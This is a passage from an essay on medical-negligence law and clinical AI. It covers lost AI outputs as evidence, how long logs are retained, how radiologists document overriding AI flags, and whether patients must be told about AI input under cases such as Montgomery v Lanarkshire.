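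In *Alexander Johnstone -v- Fawcett's Garage* (2025), Elaine Johnstone had worked in an office near a garage workshop and died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Her husband argued that, because the garage had no air-monitoring records, the judge should have accepted his expert's much higher estimate of her exposure. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the estimate contradicted facts the judge had found from other evidence. Extracts in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 260* (2025) show that the appeal judges thought adverse inferences were most relevant when the two sides give conflicting accounts and one side's failure has hampered the other.

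Suppose a nurse remembers an AI alert in the stroke case, the radiologist doesn't, and the hospital has deleted the output. This resembles *Keefe*, and a judge might believe the nurse. The missing output matters less if the hospital still has the scan and the same version of the software, because an expert can run the scan through it again. Rerunning a language model may not reproduce the original output, because it can give different answers to the same question. Even if the judge accepts there was an alert, the patient must still prove that a competent radiologist would have acted on it.

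Once its postponed duties take effect, the EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. Six months is too short for many lawsuits. In England, where the Act doesn't apply, an adult usually has three years to sue from the injury or from when they learned of it. A hospital would be wise to keep the model's output and version, and the clinician's response, for as long as it keeps the rest of the patient's record.

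### Notes that help and notes that hurt

"AI flag noted, disagree" is a bad note because it proves that the radiologist saw the warning but gives no reason for dismissing it. Writing nothing is little better, because the software's log may still show the flag.

A useful note might read: "No bleed on first reading, before AI. AI flagged bright spot near the midline. Unchanged since 2024 scan, density fits calcium. Second radiologist agrees." An expert witness can check each statement and explain why it supports the decision. If the hospital knows how often the product's flags are false, the radiologist could add that figure, since some mock jurors were more forgiving when they were told it.

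The note will count against her if it is wrong. If the spot had the density of fresh blood, the note will show that she misread the density or didn't measure it. Her recorded first judgement can also count against her, for example if she wrote "possible bleed" and changed her mind only because the model cleared the scan. Honest records carry these risks, but a hospital can also use them to learn which overrides tend to be right. A clinician who adds a note after the patient deteriorates should label it as late, because the electronic record will show when she wrote it.

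Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim* advises South African doctors that their notes must explain why they agreed or disagreed with the software and what they did next. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, proposes software that makes clinicians justify their decision whether they agree or disagree. If clinicians had to give a reason for every output, busy ones would probably choose whichever menu option closed the window fastest. A hospital would get better explanations by asking for them only after serious disagreements.

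### What should the patient be told?

*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) is the leading case in England and Scotland on what doctors must tell patients. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention this risk, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would.

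Using AI as one input among several may not be a material risk in itself. Doctors don't usually tell patients which machine analysed their blood. The case for disclosure is much stronger if the model largely determines the decision or is known to perform badly in patients like the one being treated.

A disagreement with the model is material if it reveals a serious risk or a reasonable alternative. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion would support their judgement. If Dr Parker meets that standard in judging blood thinners unreasonable for her patient, she needn't discuss them, even if other responsible doctors would prescribe them. If she considers them reasonable but prefers monitoring, she must discuss them, whether the idea came from a model, a colleague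 or a textbook.

It may still be right to tell the patient that the software disagreed, even when the alternative would have come up anyway. Pozzi and colleagues think Dr Parker has a duty to be open about the clot and about how far the AI's output influenced her judgement. Berz notes that doctors must explain uncertainty about a diagnosis or its likely outcome. The most useful explanation would cover how each option could affect the patient, why the doctor prefers one, and what would change her mind. She doesn't need to report discrepancies that further checks have resolved, such as a flag on a spot that an old scan shows to be harmless.

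Some American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others what a reasonable doctor would disclose. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* lists breach of informed consent among the legal claims that AI could lead to. In a 2020 article on informed consent and medical AI, the law professor Glenn Cohen concluded that existing doctrine generally doesn't require doctors to disclose that AI contributed to a recommendation. He saw possible exceptions when the patient asks, when the model is unusually opaque or dominates the decision, or when its purpose is to cut costs. Statutes can require more, as the Texas disclosure law does.

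A patient who sues over non-disclosure usually has to show that the information would have changed their decision and so avoided the injury. This would be difficult for a stroke patient who was unconscious when the radiologist dismissed the flag. In an emergency, doctors can treat a patient who cannot consent, and explain later. If the flag was right and the patient was seriously harmed, the explanation should mention the flag. English healthcare providers have a legal duty to be open with patients after serious safety incidents.
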